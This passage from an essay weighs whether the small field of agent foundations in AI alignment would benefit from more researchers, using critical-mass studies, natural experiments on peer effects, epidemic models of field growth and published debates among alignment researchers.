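|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 17.5 | 87.5 | 175 |
| 10 | 45 | 30 | 300 | 300 |

By this estimate, ten applied mathematicians achieve three times as much in one group as in five separate pairs. Three-quarters of the group's strength comes from interactions within its 45 pairs of members, and the rest from what the members would do alone.

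Kenna and Berche defined critical mass by asking where a university system should put its next researcher. Someone who joins a small group of $N$ people contributes their own work and a link to every existing member, which adds about $a_1 + 2b_1N$ to the group's strength. If quality levels off in groups larger than $N_c$, someone who joins one of those adds about $a_1 + b_1N_c$. The critical mass is $N_c/2$, the group size at which the two amounts are equal. A newcomer adds more to a group between $N_c/2$ and $N_c$ than to a large group. Kenna and Berche considered groups below the critical mass vulnerable in the long run.

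| Discipline | Critical mass | Size at which quality levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or less | 4 or less |
| Economics | 5 | 11 |
| Applied mathematics | 6 | 13 |
| Philosophy and theology | 10 | 19 |
| Biology | 10 | 21 |
| Physics (mostly experimental) | 13 | 25 |
| Chemistry | 18 | 36 |
| Medical sciences | 20 | 41 |

There is no abrupt change at the critical mass. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, wrote that it is "not directly perceptible or measurable", and that good research is possible in groups of any size. Some groups also differ greatly from the averages. Lancaster had the highest physics score in 2008 with 26 physicists, while the largest group, Cambridge, had 141.

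Pure mathematics is the exception. Kenna and Berche found no bend in its line, only a gentle slope much like that of large groups in applied mathematics. The smallest group had four members, so they concluded that any threshold must be at four or below. If 32 + 0.4*N* approximates the pure mathematicians' line, merging two groups of five would raise their total strength from 340 to 360, or 6%, compared with 71% for the same merger in applied mathematics.

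The benefit of merging agent foundations groups therefore depends heavily on which discipline the field resembles. The three active groups in Stephen McAleese's count have five, two and one full-time equivalents. On the applied mathematics line, their combined strength is 115, while a single group of eight would have a strength of 200. If their work is more like pure mathematics, merging them would achieve very little. The benefit is also unclear if their work resembles computer science, because three thresholds fitted that discipline's data about equally well, with critical masses of roughly 6, 16 and 25. Merging the groups would also help less than the model suggests if their members kept working on unrelated problems.

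### Does size cause quality?

Good groups can become large because they attract staff and money. Kenna and Berche accepted that this happens but doubted that it is the main explanation. They argued that otherwise quality should keep rising with size instead of levelling off. This argument is not very strong, because a famous university might run out of outstanding people to hire.

The scores may also have favoured large groups directly. In mathematics, publications made up 70% of the assessment, the research environment 20%, and signs of esteem such as prizes 10%. The research environment included income, research students and seminars, and a large department can host more seminars even if its members' research is no better.

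Even the threshold is uncertain. In applied mathematics, a smooth curve with steadily diminishing returns explained 72.8% of the variation, compared with 74.2% for the two straight lines. In statistics and operational research, Kenna and Berche estimated a threshold of about 17 people after excluding a low-scoring joint submission of 30 people from Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities, which they did not consider one cohesive group. Even without that submission, the data were compatible with a single straight line. According to Berche and colleagues, multiple analyses of citation counts have found no sign of a critical mass in the traditional sense of a sudden jump in quality.

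Larger departments usually scored higher in the assessment data, but the gains shrank as departments grew. To find out whether having more colleagues caused the higher scores, researchers need cases where group size changed for an unrelated reason.

### When colleagues disappear

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that it used to dismiss Jewish and politically unwanted academics. By the end of 1934 German universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians, among them Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody, so in *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) could compare how much the remaining scientists in each group published before and after 1933. The data covered all 33 German universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938.

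Waldinger found that neither the number nor the quality of colleagues lost from a department significantly affected the productivity of the scientists who remained. The same was true of losses within a specialty, such as theoretical physics. In the published version, Waldinger (2012) concluded that even very good scientists had no effect on the productivity of those around them.

Waldinger's result is hard to reconcile with the steep part of Kenna and Berche's line. On that line, an applied mathematics group of 11 that lost two members, about 18%, would fall from 32.5 to 27.5 in quality per person, a drop of 15%. Waldinger measured publications and citations instead of expert grades, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that there was none. Still, the German results suggest that much of the British pattern comes from strong departments growing large. The nearly flat line for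 pure mathematics does fit the German results well.

Coauthors mattered much more than nearby colleagues. In the 2008 version, a scientist of average quality who lost an average coauthor became 12.5% less productive in physics and 16.5% less productive in chemistry. Losing a better coauthor reduced productivity further. Scientists who lost someone they had not written with in the previous four years did not become less productive, so the effect seems to have depended on active collaboration. Those who lost a very good coauthor also published less of their other work, which suggests that they had been getting ideas or advice as well as joint papers. Mathematicians wrote together too rarely for Waldinger to estimate the effect for them.

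Earlier research reviewed by Waldinger partly matches his findings. Azoulay, Wang and Zivin found in 2007 that life scientists published less after a prolific coauthor died, and that the drop was no larger if the two had worked in the same place. But unlike in Germany, output fell about as much for former collaborators as for recent ones. Kim, Morse and Zingales found that good colleagues in economics and finance departments seemed to raise productivity in the 1970s and 1980s but lower it in the 1990s.

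According to another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of the local faculty was very important for how PhD students turned out but made no difference to professors. Waldinger's explanation was that young researchers do not yet have a network outside their university.

Waldinger measured the effects of losing colleagues and did not test for a productivity threshold. His finding that coauthors matter more than local colleagues applies to agent foundations better than most results do, because coauthors can work together without a department. It suggests that experienced researchers lose little by being scattered if they keep collaborating, as Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat did after MIRI closed its team. However, the German scientists who stayed had kept their salaries, so the study did not measure the effect of losing a job. Newcomers to agent foundations are worse off,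 because most have neither a local faculty nor a network.

### When newcomers arrive

The collapse of the Soviet Union provided the opposite experiment. Soviet and Western mathematicians had previously had little contact and had often specialised in different subjects, as Harvard's *After the Cold War* explains. After the collapse, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets with those whose research did not. If more colleagues and new ideas make mathematicians more productive, the Americans whose research overlapped should have gained more.

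Borjas and Doran found that after Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States, American mathematicians in the fields most exposed to their competition became less productive. These Americans became more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The émigrés' own work made up for the lost output, but the study found no evidence that they greatly increased total output.

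A likely reason is that the number of university jobs did not grow with the number of mathematicians. A talented Soviet mathematician who took a post left one fewer for an American. Journal space and the attention of other mathematicians were limited too. Total research output might have grown much more if universities had created a new post for every newcomer.

This study measures how extra people affect productivity across a whole field, but American mathematics must already have been far above any productivity threshold. The results therefore can't show what would happen if a field of 15 people doubled in size. Crowding is also unlikely on a problem such as tiling agents, which Abram Demski studies almost alone. But the competition for jobs applies directly to agent foundations. If funders pay for about 15 people and 30 good ones apply, the extra applicants may improve the average quality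 of those funded, but they will not add many researcher-years.

### Small teams and large fields

Size may also affect the kind of work people do. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured whether a paper had replaced the work it built on. If later authors cite the paper but not its sources, it has probably given them a new starting point. If they cite both, it has probably added to an existing line of work. The measure is

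$$D = \frac{n_{\text{paper only}} - n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{paper only}} + n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{sources only}}}$$

If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both it and its sources, and twelve cite only the sources, *D* is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. *D* ranges from −1 to 1, and a paper that has completely displaced its sources scores 1.

Small teams had higher scores on average, and large teams more often developed recent, popular ideas. Most of the difference remained when Wu, Wang and Evans followed the same people as they moved between small and large teams, so it was not mainly due to small and large teams having different people or topics. Early work on computability fits this pattern, since Turing, Church and Gödel each published their main results alone.

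Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli criticised the measure in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* (2024). Reference lists have become longer over the decades, which gives later papers more chances to cite both a paper and its sources and pushes *D* towards zero. Teams have also grown, so a comparison that mixes old and new papers can make large teams look less original than they are. This weakens the result, but less for comparisons among papers from the same period.

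The study measures a productivity effect in teams that write one paper together, which are much smaller than departments. Its results are not a reason to keep a field small, because a field of a thousand people can consist entirely of teams of two. They are mildly encouraging for agent foundations, because its teams rarely have more than five people and the field needs new concepts more than refinements of old ones.

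In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied whole fields, using about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers a year, a larger share of citations went to already famous papers, and the list of its most-cited papers changed less. New papers were less likely to become highly cited or to displace older work. Chu and Evans suggested that readers with too much to read rely on well-known papers, so a promising new idea never gets enough attention to spread. Their evidence is mostly correlational, and part of it uses the measure that Petersen and colleagues criticised.

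Chu and Evans found that progress slows once a field grows above a certain size, which is the reverse of a critical mass. Agent foundations is far below that size. Arb Research listed ten papers and posts for the field's core agenda in one year, few enough for anyone in the field to read them all. The problem Chu and Evans describe could still affect agent foundations, because its researchers also compete for readers with the rest of AI research, which is enormous.

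### How fields recruit

The replacement threshold has a mathematical theory of its own, borrowed from the study of epidemics. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, treated a new research topic as something people catch from each other. Susceptible people (*S*) might take up the topic. Exposed people (*E*) are learning it but have not yet published. Active people (*I*) publish on it and can pass it on, and recovered people (*R*) have stopped. If *N* is everyone together, the main equations are

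$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \beta S\frac{I}{N} - \kappa E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \kappa E - \gamma I$$

Each active researcher interests up to *β* newcomers a year, and fewer if many people have already encountered the topic. Training takes 1/*κ* years on average, and people then stay active for 1/*γ* years. The equations leave out a term for repeated contacts during training, which made little difference in most of the fields.

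At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so one active researcher recruits *β* people a year for 1/*γ* years. The total is the reproductive number:

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

The field grows if this number is above 1, because each researcher more than replaces themselves, and shrinks if the number is below 1, however many people the field starts with.

Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to the number of authors in six fields:

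| Field | Years in training | Years active | Reproductive number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prions and scrapie | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Quantum computing | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Cosmological inflation | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |

The curves fit well, but the individual reproductive numbers are less reliable. Research on cosmological inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast, grew by a steady number of authors a year, and a wide range of contact rates would have fitted almost equally well. Its reproductive number of 64 therefore doesn't mean that each physicist recruited 64 others. All six fields also grew large enough to be worth studying, so their reproductive numbers were almost certain to be above 1.

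A better-documented case is the spread of Feynman diagrams, the drawings that physicists use to organise calculations about particles. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues used historical records of who learned the method from whom, and counted its users by searching physics journals page by page. In the early years, people nearly always learned the method through personal contact. Over 80% of early users in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union were graduate students or postdocs when they started, because older physicists did not retrain. Even with such good records, estimates of the method's reproductive number varied widely. For Japan, the best fit gave 50, but the average over all good fits was 17.

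One version of their model allows people to give up during training. If trainees and active researchers leave at the same yearly rate *μ*, the reproductive number becomes

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\mu}\times\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\mu}$$

The last fraction is the share of trainees who finish. Suppose that training in agent foundations takes two years, so *κ* is 0.5. If people stay for five years on average, *μ* is 0.2 and 71% finish, so each active researcher must attract 0.28 newcomers a year to keep the field going. If people stay for only one year on average, *μ* is 1 and a third finish, so each researcher must attract three newcomers a year. A field of 15.5 full-time researchers would need about 4 newcomers a year in the first case and about 47 in the second.

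This part of the theory applies well to agent foundations, since it doesn't require departments. A department helps mainly by paying people long enough to finish their training and then teach others. The theory supports the impression that short grants are a bigger obstacle for the field than a lack of interested beginners.

The equations are less reliable for a very small field because they leave out chance. If each researcher replaces themselves 1.2 times on average, and people join and leave independently, a field that starts with *n* active researchers has a $(1/1.2)^n$ chance of eventually dying out. That is 40% for five people and 6% for fifteen, so headcount offers some protection. But people don't always leave independently, as when MIRI closed its team and several researchers lost their jobs on the same day.

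Sceptics can also stop a field from growing. Lev Landau, one of the most influential Soviet physicists, blocked discussion of Feynman diagrams in his seminar and told a student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. One version of the model includes sceptics, who permanently remove people from the pool of possible recruits. With a reproductive number of 2, the idea can't spread if more than half the population has already rejected it or lost interest. If the researchers best known for founding agent foundations now say publicly that it won't succeed in time, they may have a similar effect on recruitment.

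Bettencourt and colleagues also tested whether a field's output grows faster than its number of newcomers. Twice as many new authors a year went with about 2.5 times as many new papers in carbon nanotubes, but only 1.7 times as many in prion research. In quantum computing, papers increased in proportion to new authors until the mid-1990s, but afterwards a doubling of new authors came with about 2.6 times as many papers. The change came after Peter Shor and Lov Grover found algorithms that a quantum computer could run much faster than an ordinary one. Funding also increased, so the algorithms may not be the only cause, but the field had existed for over two decades without any increase in papers per newcomer. If agent foundations is at a similar stage, recruiting more people would increase papers only in proportion, and a larger gain would require a discovery like Shor's. Paper counts don't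 measure how much researchers learned from the papers, though.

### When scattered groups join up

Young fields usually consist of separate small groups. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, mapped the coauthor networks of eight fields. In successful fields the groups eventually merged, so that most authors were connected through a chain of coauthors. The average number of coauthors per person also rose as the networks grew. In cosmological inflation, it rose by about 30% with each doubling of the number of authors.

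There was no fixed size at which this happened. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, estimated how many authors each of nine fields had when its network joined up:

| Field | Authors when the network joined up |
|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu | 18 |
| Prions and scrapie | 61 |
| Cosmological inflation | 114 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 157 |
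| Quantum computing | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 228 |
| String theory | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 |

The largest number is about 350 times the smallest, but the average number of coauthors per person at that moment varied only from about 1.7 to 4. Bettencourt and Kaiser thought shared concepts and techniques made the difference by letting people who had worked separately collaborate on the same questions. Cold fusion, the search for nuclear fusion at room temperature, had 1,637 authors by 2005 but never joined up. Its researchers shared a goal but had no experiment or theory they could all build on.

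A connected coauthorship network doesn't prove that a field has made a breakthrough, since the networks of entire archives of physics papers also become connected, though they cover many fields. Bettencourt and Kaiser therefore regarded a connected network as probably necessary for success but not sufficient. Even that conclusion is tentative, because their sample included only one failed field.

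Coauthorship networks are the closest available measurement of the checking threshold, but coauthors and checkers are often different people. Paul Bernays, for example, found errors in Turing's paper but never coauthored one with him. Coauthorship networks miss even more of the checking in theoretical subjects. According to *Who is the best connected scientist?*, the largest cluster contains 80% or 90% of authors in most scientific databases, but a smaller share in high-energy theory and computer science. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* shows that mathematics is also more fragmented than physics or neuroscience.

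In agent foundations, how researchers are connected may matter more than how many there are. Around the time the collaboration networks of the fields in the table joined up, each looked like a chain of tight clusters with only a few links between neighbours. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggested that postdocs create many of these links, because they change university every few years and write papers with new people each time. Agent foundations has hardly any postdocs. Its conferences and fellowships bring people together, but usually too briefly to write a paper. Losing one well-connected person could also cut off a cluster from the rest of the field.

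MIRI's researchers were nevertheless connected through coauthorship early on. Demski wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, Garrabrant wrote *Logical Induction* with Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, and both Soares and Taylor had written papers with Benya Fallenstein. According to Bettencourt and Kaiser, researchers in the larger fields needed shared concepts before they became connected in this way, but a handful of people at one institute could do so without first agreeing on what an agent is.

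## Arguments over whether more researchers would have helped

People who work on agent foundations and people who have given up on it have argued for years about whether more researchers would help. One way to compare their arguments is to ask what would happen if the field grew tenfold, from about 15.5 FTEs to about 155.

### The case that few people have tried

In their 2023 dialogue, Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott assumed that agent foundations is worth doing and discussed how to strengthen it. The research seemed promising to MacDermott because most scenarios in which AI goes badly wrong involve agents pursuing goals people don't want them to pursue, and existing mathematical accounts of agency are not much use for understanding or preventing this. Better accounts seemed within reach to MacDermott because agency looks like something mathematics could describe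 well, and few person-hours had gone into trying. MacDermott thought there was not yet much evidence that it can't be done.

Gietelink Oldenziel thought that alignment research was using only a tiny fraction of the world's scientific talent, and that many promising young people were wasting their energy repeating existing work. Gietelink Oldenziel proposed backing many small, highly specialised groups, as a venture capitalist would, knowing that most would fail. Ammann wanted people from different disciplines to study agency and stay in contact, since every approach leaves out details that another might capture.

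MacDermott also suggested a way around the shortage of senior people. Junior alignment researchers would become assistants to established scientists in subjects such as complexity science or information theory, and each pair would look for a connection to alignment. The scientist would supply the expertise, and the assistant would know the standard objections that could defeat a newcomer's plan. Gietelink Oldenziel warned that money doesn't persuade academics, who have to believe that the problem is interesting and that their own methods might solve it.

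On this view, a field of 155 researchers would make some fundamental discoveries, but only a small fraction of the newcomers would make them. Low output per person would not be evidence against the argument, so it is hard to refute in the short run.

### How much a decade without success proves

Suppose that in 2012 someone thought there was a 50% chance that a satisfactory theory of agency was possible. Four people then looked for one for ten years, or 40 researcher-years, and did not find it. How much should that person's confidence fall?

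Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, gives a formula for this kind of question. Let $p$ be the initial probability that an approach can work. If it can, success comes at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per unit of effort. After an amount of effort $K$ without success, that probability has fallen to a value $q$ that satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times e^{-\lambda K}$$

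The term $e^{-\lambda K}$ is the chance of having found nothing yet if the approach works. In this example, $p$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the average number of researcher-years needed to find a theory, if one is possible. Nobody knows that number, so the table uses four totals from the history of logic and information theory. The last column shows the result if forty people had worked for the same ten years and also failed.

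| If a theory would take as much work as | Researcher-years | Confidence after 40 | Confidence after 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision problem | 23 | 15% | under 0.1% |
| Founding information theory | 52 | 32% | under 0.1% |
| Early logic as a whole | 280 | 46% | 19% |
| The search for practical codes | 6,000 | 49.8% | 48% |

If developing a theory of agency takes about as much work as early logic did, MacDermott is right, and four people's failure over a decade is very weak evidence that something is wrong. It is strong evidence if the task is more like solving the decision problem.

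In early logic, forty people would have had a 38% chance of finding the theory within the decade, compared with 7% for four. A failure by forty would also have been much more informative, so a larger field can find out sooner whether it should give up.

The formula covers only complete success, but researchers can also judge partial progress. One participant in an online debate doubted that ten years of work had achieved a tenth of what was needed. Another replied that the progress was good for such a small field, and that the main problem was lack of time. These judgements are compatible. If 40 researcher-years are less than a tenth of the work, the whole job takes more than 400, or over a century for four people.

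It is also hard to tell whether an approach failed because it was wrong or because the problem is hard. Wu worked out that someone unsure about both the approach and the problem's difficulty should try one approach for a while, then a second, and if that also fails, go back and work on both. The second failure suggests that the problem is hard, so the first approach may have deserved more time. If Vanessa Kosoy's and John Wentworth's programmes stall too, that would be a reason to revisit MIRI's old ideas. Coding theorists benefited from returning to Gallager's codes after 30 years.

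Wu's formula requires a guess at the average amount of work. In a 2014 essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a method for people who don't know even the order of magnitude. They assume that the problem takes somewhere between $x$ and $y$ units of work, and that each doubling within that range is equally likely to bring success. The chance of success by the time the total reaches $z$ is then

$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

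By the middle estimate, people have put 138 researcher-years into agent foundations, so $x$ is at least 138. If the problem could take up to a thousand times that, eight more years at the current size would bring the total to 262 and give a 9% chance of success. Eight years with 155 FTEs would bring it to 1,378 and give a 33% chance. Ten times as many people would be a little under four times as likely to succeed.

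Both percentages are probably too high. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that researchers can often see that a solution is not close, and that some problems are impossible. The calculations also assume that a researcher-year is equally useful however many other people are working, which Nate Soares disputes.

### Whether researchers stack

Soares argued that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack", meaning that adding people doesn't bring a solution much closer, because each capable newcomer starts a new direction instead of speeding up an old one. Dovetail's first fellowship fits this description, since its four fellows chose four different projects. Logical induction is a counterexample, because five people wrote that paper together and built on earlier partial solutions by MIRI's researchers. Perhaps adding people helps more once somebody has stated a problem precisely enough for others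 to join in.

A toy model makes Soares's argument easier to test. In the model, each researcher works alone on their own direction, which takes 30 years on average, and the field succeeds when the first person finishes. The table shows the average time to success under three assumptions.

| Number of people | Every direction takes exactly 30 years | At least 20 years, plus a random time averaging 10 | Random time averaging 30, no minimum |
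|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 21 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 20.1 years | 4 months |

If every direction takes exactly 30 years, a hundred people finish a hundred theories at the same moment, and nobody gets an answer any sooner. If the times vary widely, extra people help a great deal. The last column assumes that a direction is equally likely to succeed in any month, however long someone has worked on it. The chance that one person is still unfinished after *t* years is then $e^{-t/30}$, and the chance that all *k* people are unfinished is

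$$\left(e^{-t/30}\right)^k = e^{-kt/30}$$

The first success therefore comes *k* times as fast.

The last column can't be right for agent foundations. A newcomer can hardly learn the subject in four months, let alone complete it. The field's record also counts against it. If people had spent 138 researcher-years on separate directions of this kind, there would be a 99% chance that at least one had succeeded by now. So either research directions take much longer than 30 years on average, or they have a long minimum duration, or many of them never succeed.

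When the minimum time is long, Soares is nearly right about further growth. In the middle column, going from one person to ten saves nine years, but going from ten to a hundred saves less than one year.

The number of researchers matters more if most research directions fail. In the online discussion *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, one participant proposed setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, and assuming that perhaps 1% would succeed. At that rate, the present field, which could fill about four such teams, would have a 4% chance of at least one success. Forty teams would have a 33% chance and a hundred teams 63%. These figures assume that the teams succeed or fail independently. If they all start from the same mistaken idea of what an agent is, they will all fail.

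Another participant, who had worked in academia, attributed the lack of stacking to how rarely two researchers suit each other. The participant put the odds that two competent people interested in the same topic would see a new problem in a similar way, and get on well enough to make each other more productive, at somewhere between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. If those odds apply to every pair, the expected number of good matches among 15 people, who form 105 pairs, is between 0.1 and 0.5. Among 150 people, who form 11,175 pairs, it is between 11 and 56. Tenfold growth would thus produce about a hundred times as many partnerships, provided that the right people meet.

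The odds are one person's impression, and they look too pessimistic for agent foundations. Wentworth and David Lorell work together, as Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski did at MIRI, even though the field has never been large. People who choose such an unusual subject may already think alike. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) found that AI agents gained from sharing their work mainly when they could measure progress, which is hard to do in agent foundations.

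#### Work that has to happen in order

Soares had a second argument, which applies even if researchers cooperate well. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagined that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 researcher-years. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, and adding people doesn't speed up any of them, so the whole job takes at least 25 years.

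At its current size, agent foundations would need about 65 years to do all this work. A field of 155 researchers would finish in 25 years, and making that field ten times larger would not save any more time. A small field can therefore gain a lot from growth even when some of the work has to be done in order.

However, Soares thought most theoretical work was among the long pieces. If agent foundations consists only of long pieces, four people (the average size of MIRI's team) are enough, and ten times as many would not produce the result any sooner. He still wrote that the subject deserved far more effort, which makes sense if nobody knows in advance which four people will succeed.

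Soares expects long pieces because a technical field often grows up around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation then learns the techniques, becomes dissatisfied with the concepts and finds better ones. Early logic fits this picture fairly well, since 57 years passed between Frege's system and Turing's machines. Information theory fits it badly because Shannon needed only about eight years, though he could build on work by Nyquist and Hartley. The 25-year figure is only an illustration, and Soares said his real views were more complicated.

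One commenter on his note argued that once somebody has found the right framework, large numbers of people can improve and apply it. This is roughly what happened after 1948, when coding theorists spent perhaps a hundred times as many researcher-years on Shannon's problem as its founders had. Another commenter doubted that anyone can identify the slow pieces in advance, since people may need the results of faster work to know which long projects matter.

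Participants in *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* also suggested speeding up individual researchers. Assistants could take over chores, and experts could answer questions that would otherwise take weeks of reading. If these tasks take up 40% of a theorist's working week, help could shorten a 30-year project to 18 years at best. Demski lost much of half a year to applications and discussions about his job, so some of this help would be useful well before the field grows tenfold.

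#### Whether growth brings new ideas

Soares complained that newcomers go their own way, while others have complained that they don't. In a 2022 online debate about the size of the AI safety field, one participant argued that large groups tend towards conformity, and that the field had produced fewer promising new research agendas as it grew. Leading researchers had also told this person that newcomers with little background were making it harder to think. If the same happened in agent foundations, 155 people might explore fewer directions than 15 do now.

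The other side replied that the newcomers could work in hundreds of small organisations, where nobody has to deal with thousands of colleagues. This would reduce crowding but not necessarily conformity, since small organisations often apply to the same few funders. Both complaints may be true of different people, because the most independent newcomers may start their own agendas while the rest join whichever agenda offers a mentor and a grant. If so, the effect of adding researchers would depend as much on who joins as on how many do.

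### Whether rare ability matters more than numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky took an extreme position in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that the field of AI safety could not recognise real progress, and that an extra billion dollars would produce mostly noise and drown out what little progress people were making elsewhere. At the rate Demski asked for, a billion dollars would pay for about 6,900 researcher-years, or 50 times the total in the middle estimate for agent foundations.

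Yudkowsky thought the crucial ability was noticing for oneself why a plan for safe AI would fail. He did not know how to teach it. He also doubted that funders could buy it by offering famous scientists $5 million each, because those scientists had mostly proved themselves in fields where it is quickly obvious whether a result is good, and might do much worse where it isn't. He accepted that very talented people who were young, interested and well read had a better chance than others.

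Yudkowsky's main evidence was that nobody else had written a list like his, although he had wanted someone to for years. This is weak evidence, because people may have noticed the same problems but not wanted to write about them, and Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that some might be unable to explain them.

Even if he is right, numbers still matter, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a rare ability. If one newcomer in 200 has it, growing from 15 people to 155 would give about an even chance of finding at least one. Yudkowsky seems to accept part of this. In the same list, he imagined that in a world that handles AI well, half of the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead. But he rejected hiring people whom nobody can evaluate. If tenfold growth mostly added such people, the field would have far more papers, and its few good judges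 would have less time for each.

Wentworth (2024) set a lower and more specific standard in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He thought that making any progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. Most newcomers had come through student clubs and were fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

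Wentworth also described how a field can fill up with people doing easy work. A newcomer who tries a hard problem for a few months correctly sees that they are getting nowhere and leaves, while one who picks an easier problem has something to show funders and stays. After many rounds of this, most of the field works on easy problems, whether or not they matter. He compared it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. If he is right, ten times as many people from the same clubs would help very little with the hard problems, while a few dozen physicists might help a lot.

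A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought he got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of participants in MATS, the mentoring programme. The reviewer also argued that it is often sensible to work on a problem because it is tractable. Another reader questioned whether physicists are special, since physics has experiments that expose bad ideas, and physicists' success there may owe as much to the subject as to the people. A third reader thought that physics-style ability was the wrong thing to look for, and that the field needed people who could invent concepts, notice their own confusion and connect details to the larger picture.

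*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) makes a more general case against relying on exceptional individuals. It cites research suggesting that progress usually comes from groups of people who think differently, because they consider more possibilities and keep unpopular ones under consideration. One example is the long dispute over what causes peptic ulcers. The paper also relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. But the theorem assumes that everyone can tell when one solution is better than another. Yudkowsky's complaint was that people in AI safety can't, so the theorem doesn't address his objection.

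Ability and numbers may both be necessary. In another online debate, one participant argued that rapid progress on deep technical problems has usually required a few field-transforming geniuses, over a hundred other top researchers, or both. By that standard, nobody has made even a half-hearted attempt at alignment. A serious attempt would have a dozen people of Garrabrant's calibre at each of a dozen universities, or 144 people, which is close to a tenfold expansion. The participant warned that even some such fields make little progress. Someone who largely agreed thought the problem might take many hundreds of such people.

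These estimates rest on impressions of how other fields advanced. Nine people were enough to settle the decision problem, although several were geniuses by almost any standard.

### Objections to the field's method

Some critics think the number of researchers is irrelevant because researchers in the field have no way to find out that they are wrong. Alex Altair's post *Agent foundations* defends working without experiments, and its comments contain some of the most detailed criticism.

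Altair argued that most sciences observe something and look for the underlying laws, whereas people who study AI already know many of the laws. They know how computation works and how a learning algorithm starts out, but not how the resulting systems will behave, such as what share of them will seek power. He thought more observations would not help with his own questions, because he already had the information he needed but had not yet understood it.

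Altair's favourite comparison was the theory of computation. Once researchers had a good definition of computing, they could prove useful theorems without checking each one on a machine. They also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. Altair believed that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation if they had thought the world depended on it.

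According to the longest reply, this is a selection effect, because people remember the theory of computation and forget the elegant theories that never proved useful. Computation may also be unusually easy to define. The critic thought researchers should first find out how far people and current AI models behave like agents, which they can't do by proof alone.

A defender answered by listing ideas that began with thought or mathematics, including Einstein's relativity, Galileo's thought experiments, information theory and Turing's machines. The defender added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a method with a low success rate can be worth using if its successes are valuable enough. The critic replied that scientists later tested such ideas against observations and threw out the ones that failed. By this standard, the field is at fault because it has no plan for testing its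 ideas.

Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers, but one reader pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered Hilbert's decision problem, a question in pure mathematics. This history partly supports agent foundations, since it shows that work with no practical aim can turn out to be extremely useful. But Turing had an exact question, so he could tell when he had answered it without running an experiment. Altair is still looking for the right definitions and has no such question.

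Another critic compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists struggle to test because its subject matter is so far from anything they can measure. Altair replied that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions fit reality. By "experiments", he said, he had meant things like running machine learning code. He did not yet have a theory to test and would not be surprised to need a few more years.

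Supporters of experiments and supporters of theory accuse each other of choosing problems they can make progress on over problems that matter more. Wentworth says this of people who experiment on current AI models. A critic of his post was tempted to say the same of theorists, since anyone can make up a simplified model and prove something about it. Both have a point, because researchers can publish a measurement or a proof as a definite result whether or not it helps with the original problem.

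If the critics are right, a field of 155 would prove about ten times as many theorems but be no better at predicting what real AI systems do. Altair's view implies that it should eventually produce predictions that researchers can check, though perhaps not for several years. A researcher commenting on his post offered an early example, having predicted that language models, without extra training, would come reasonably close to an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data. That apparently turned out to be true, but the researcher called the connection very loose and was still working on a better example.

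## AI systems as additional research labour

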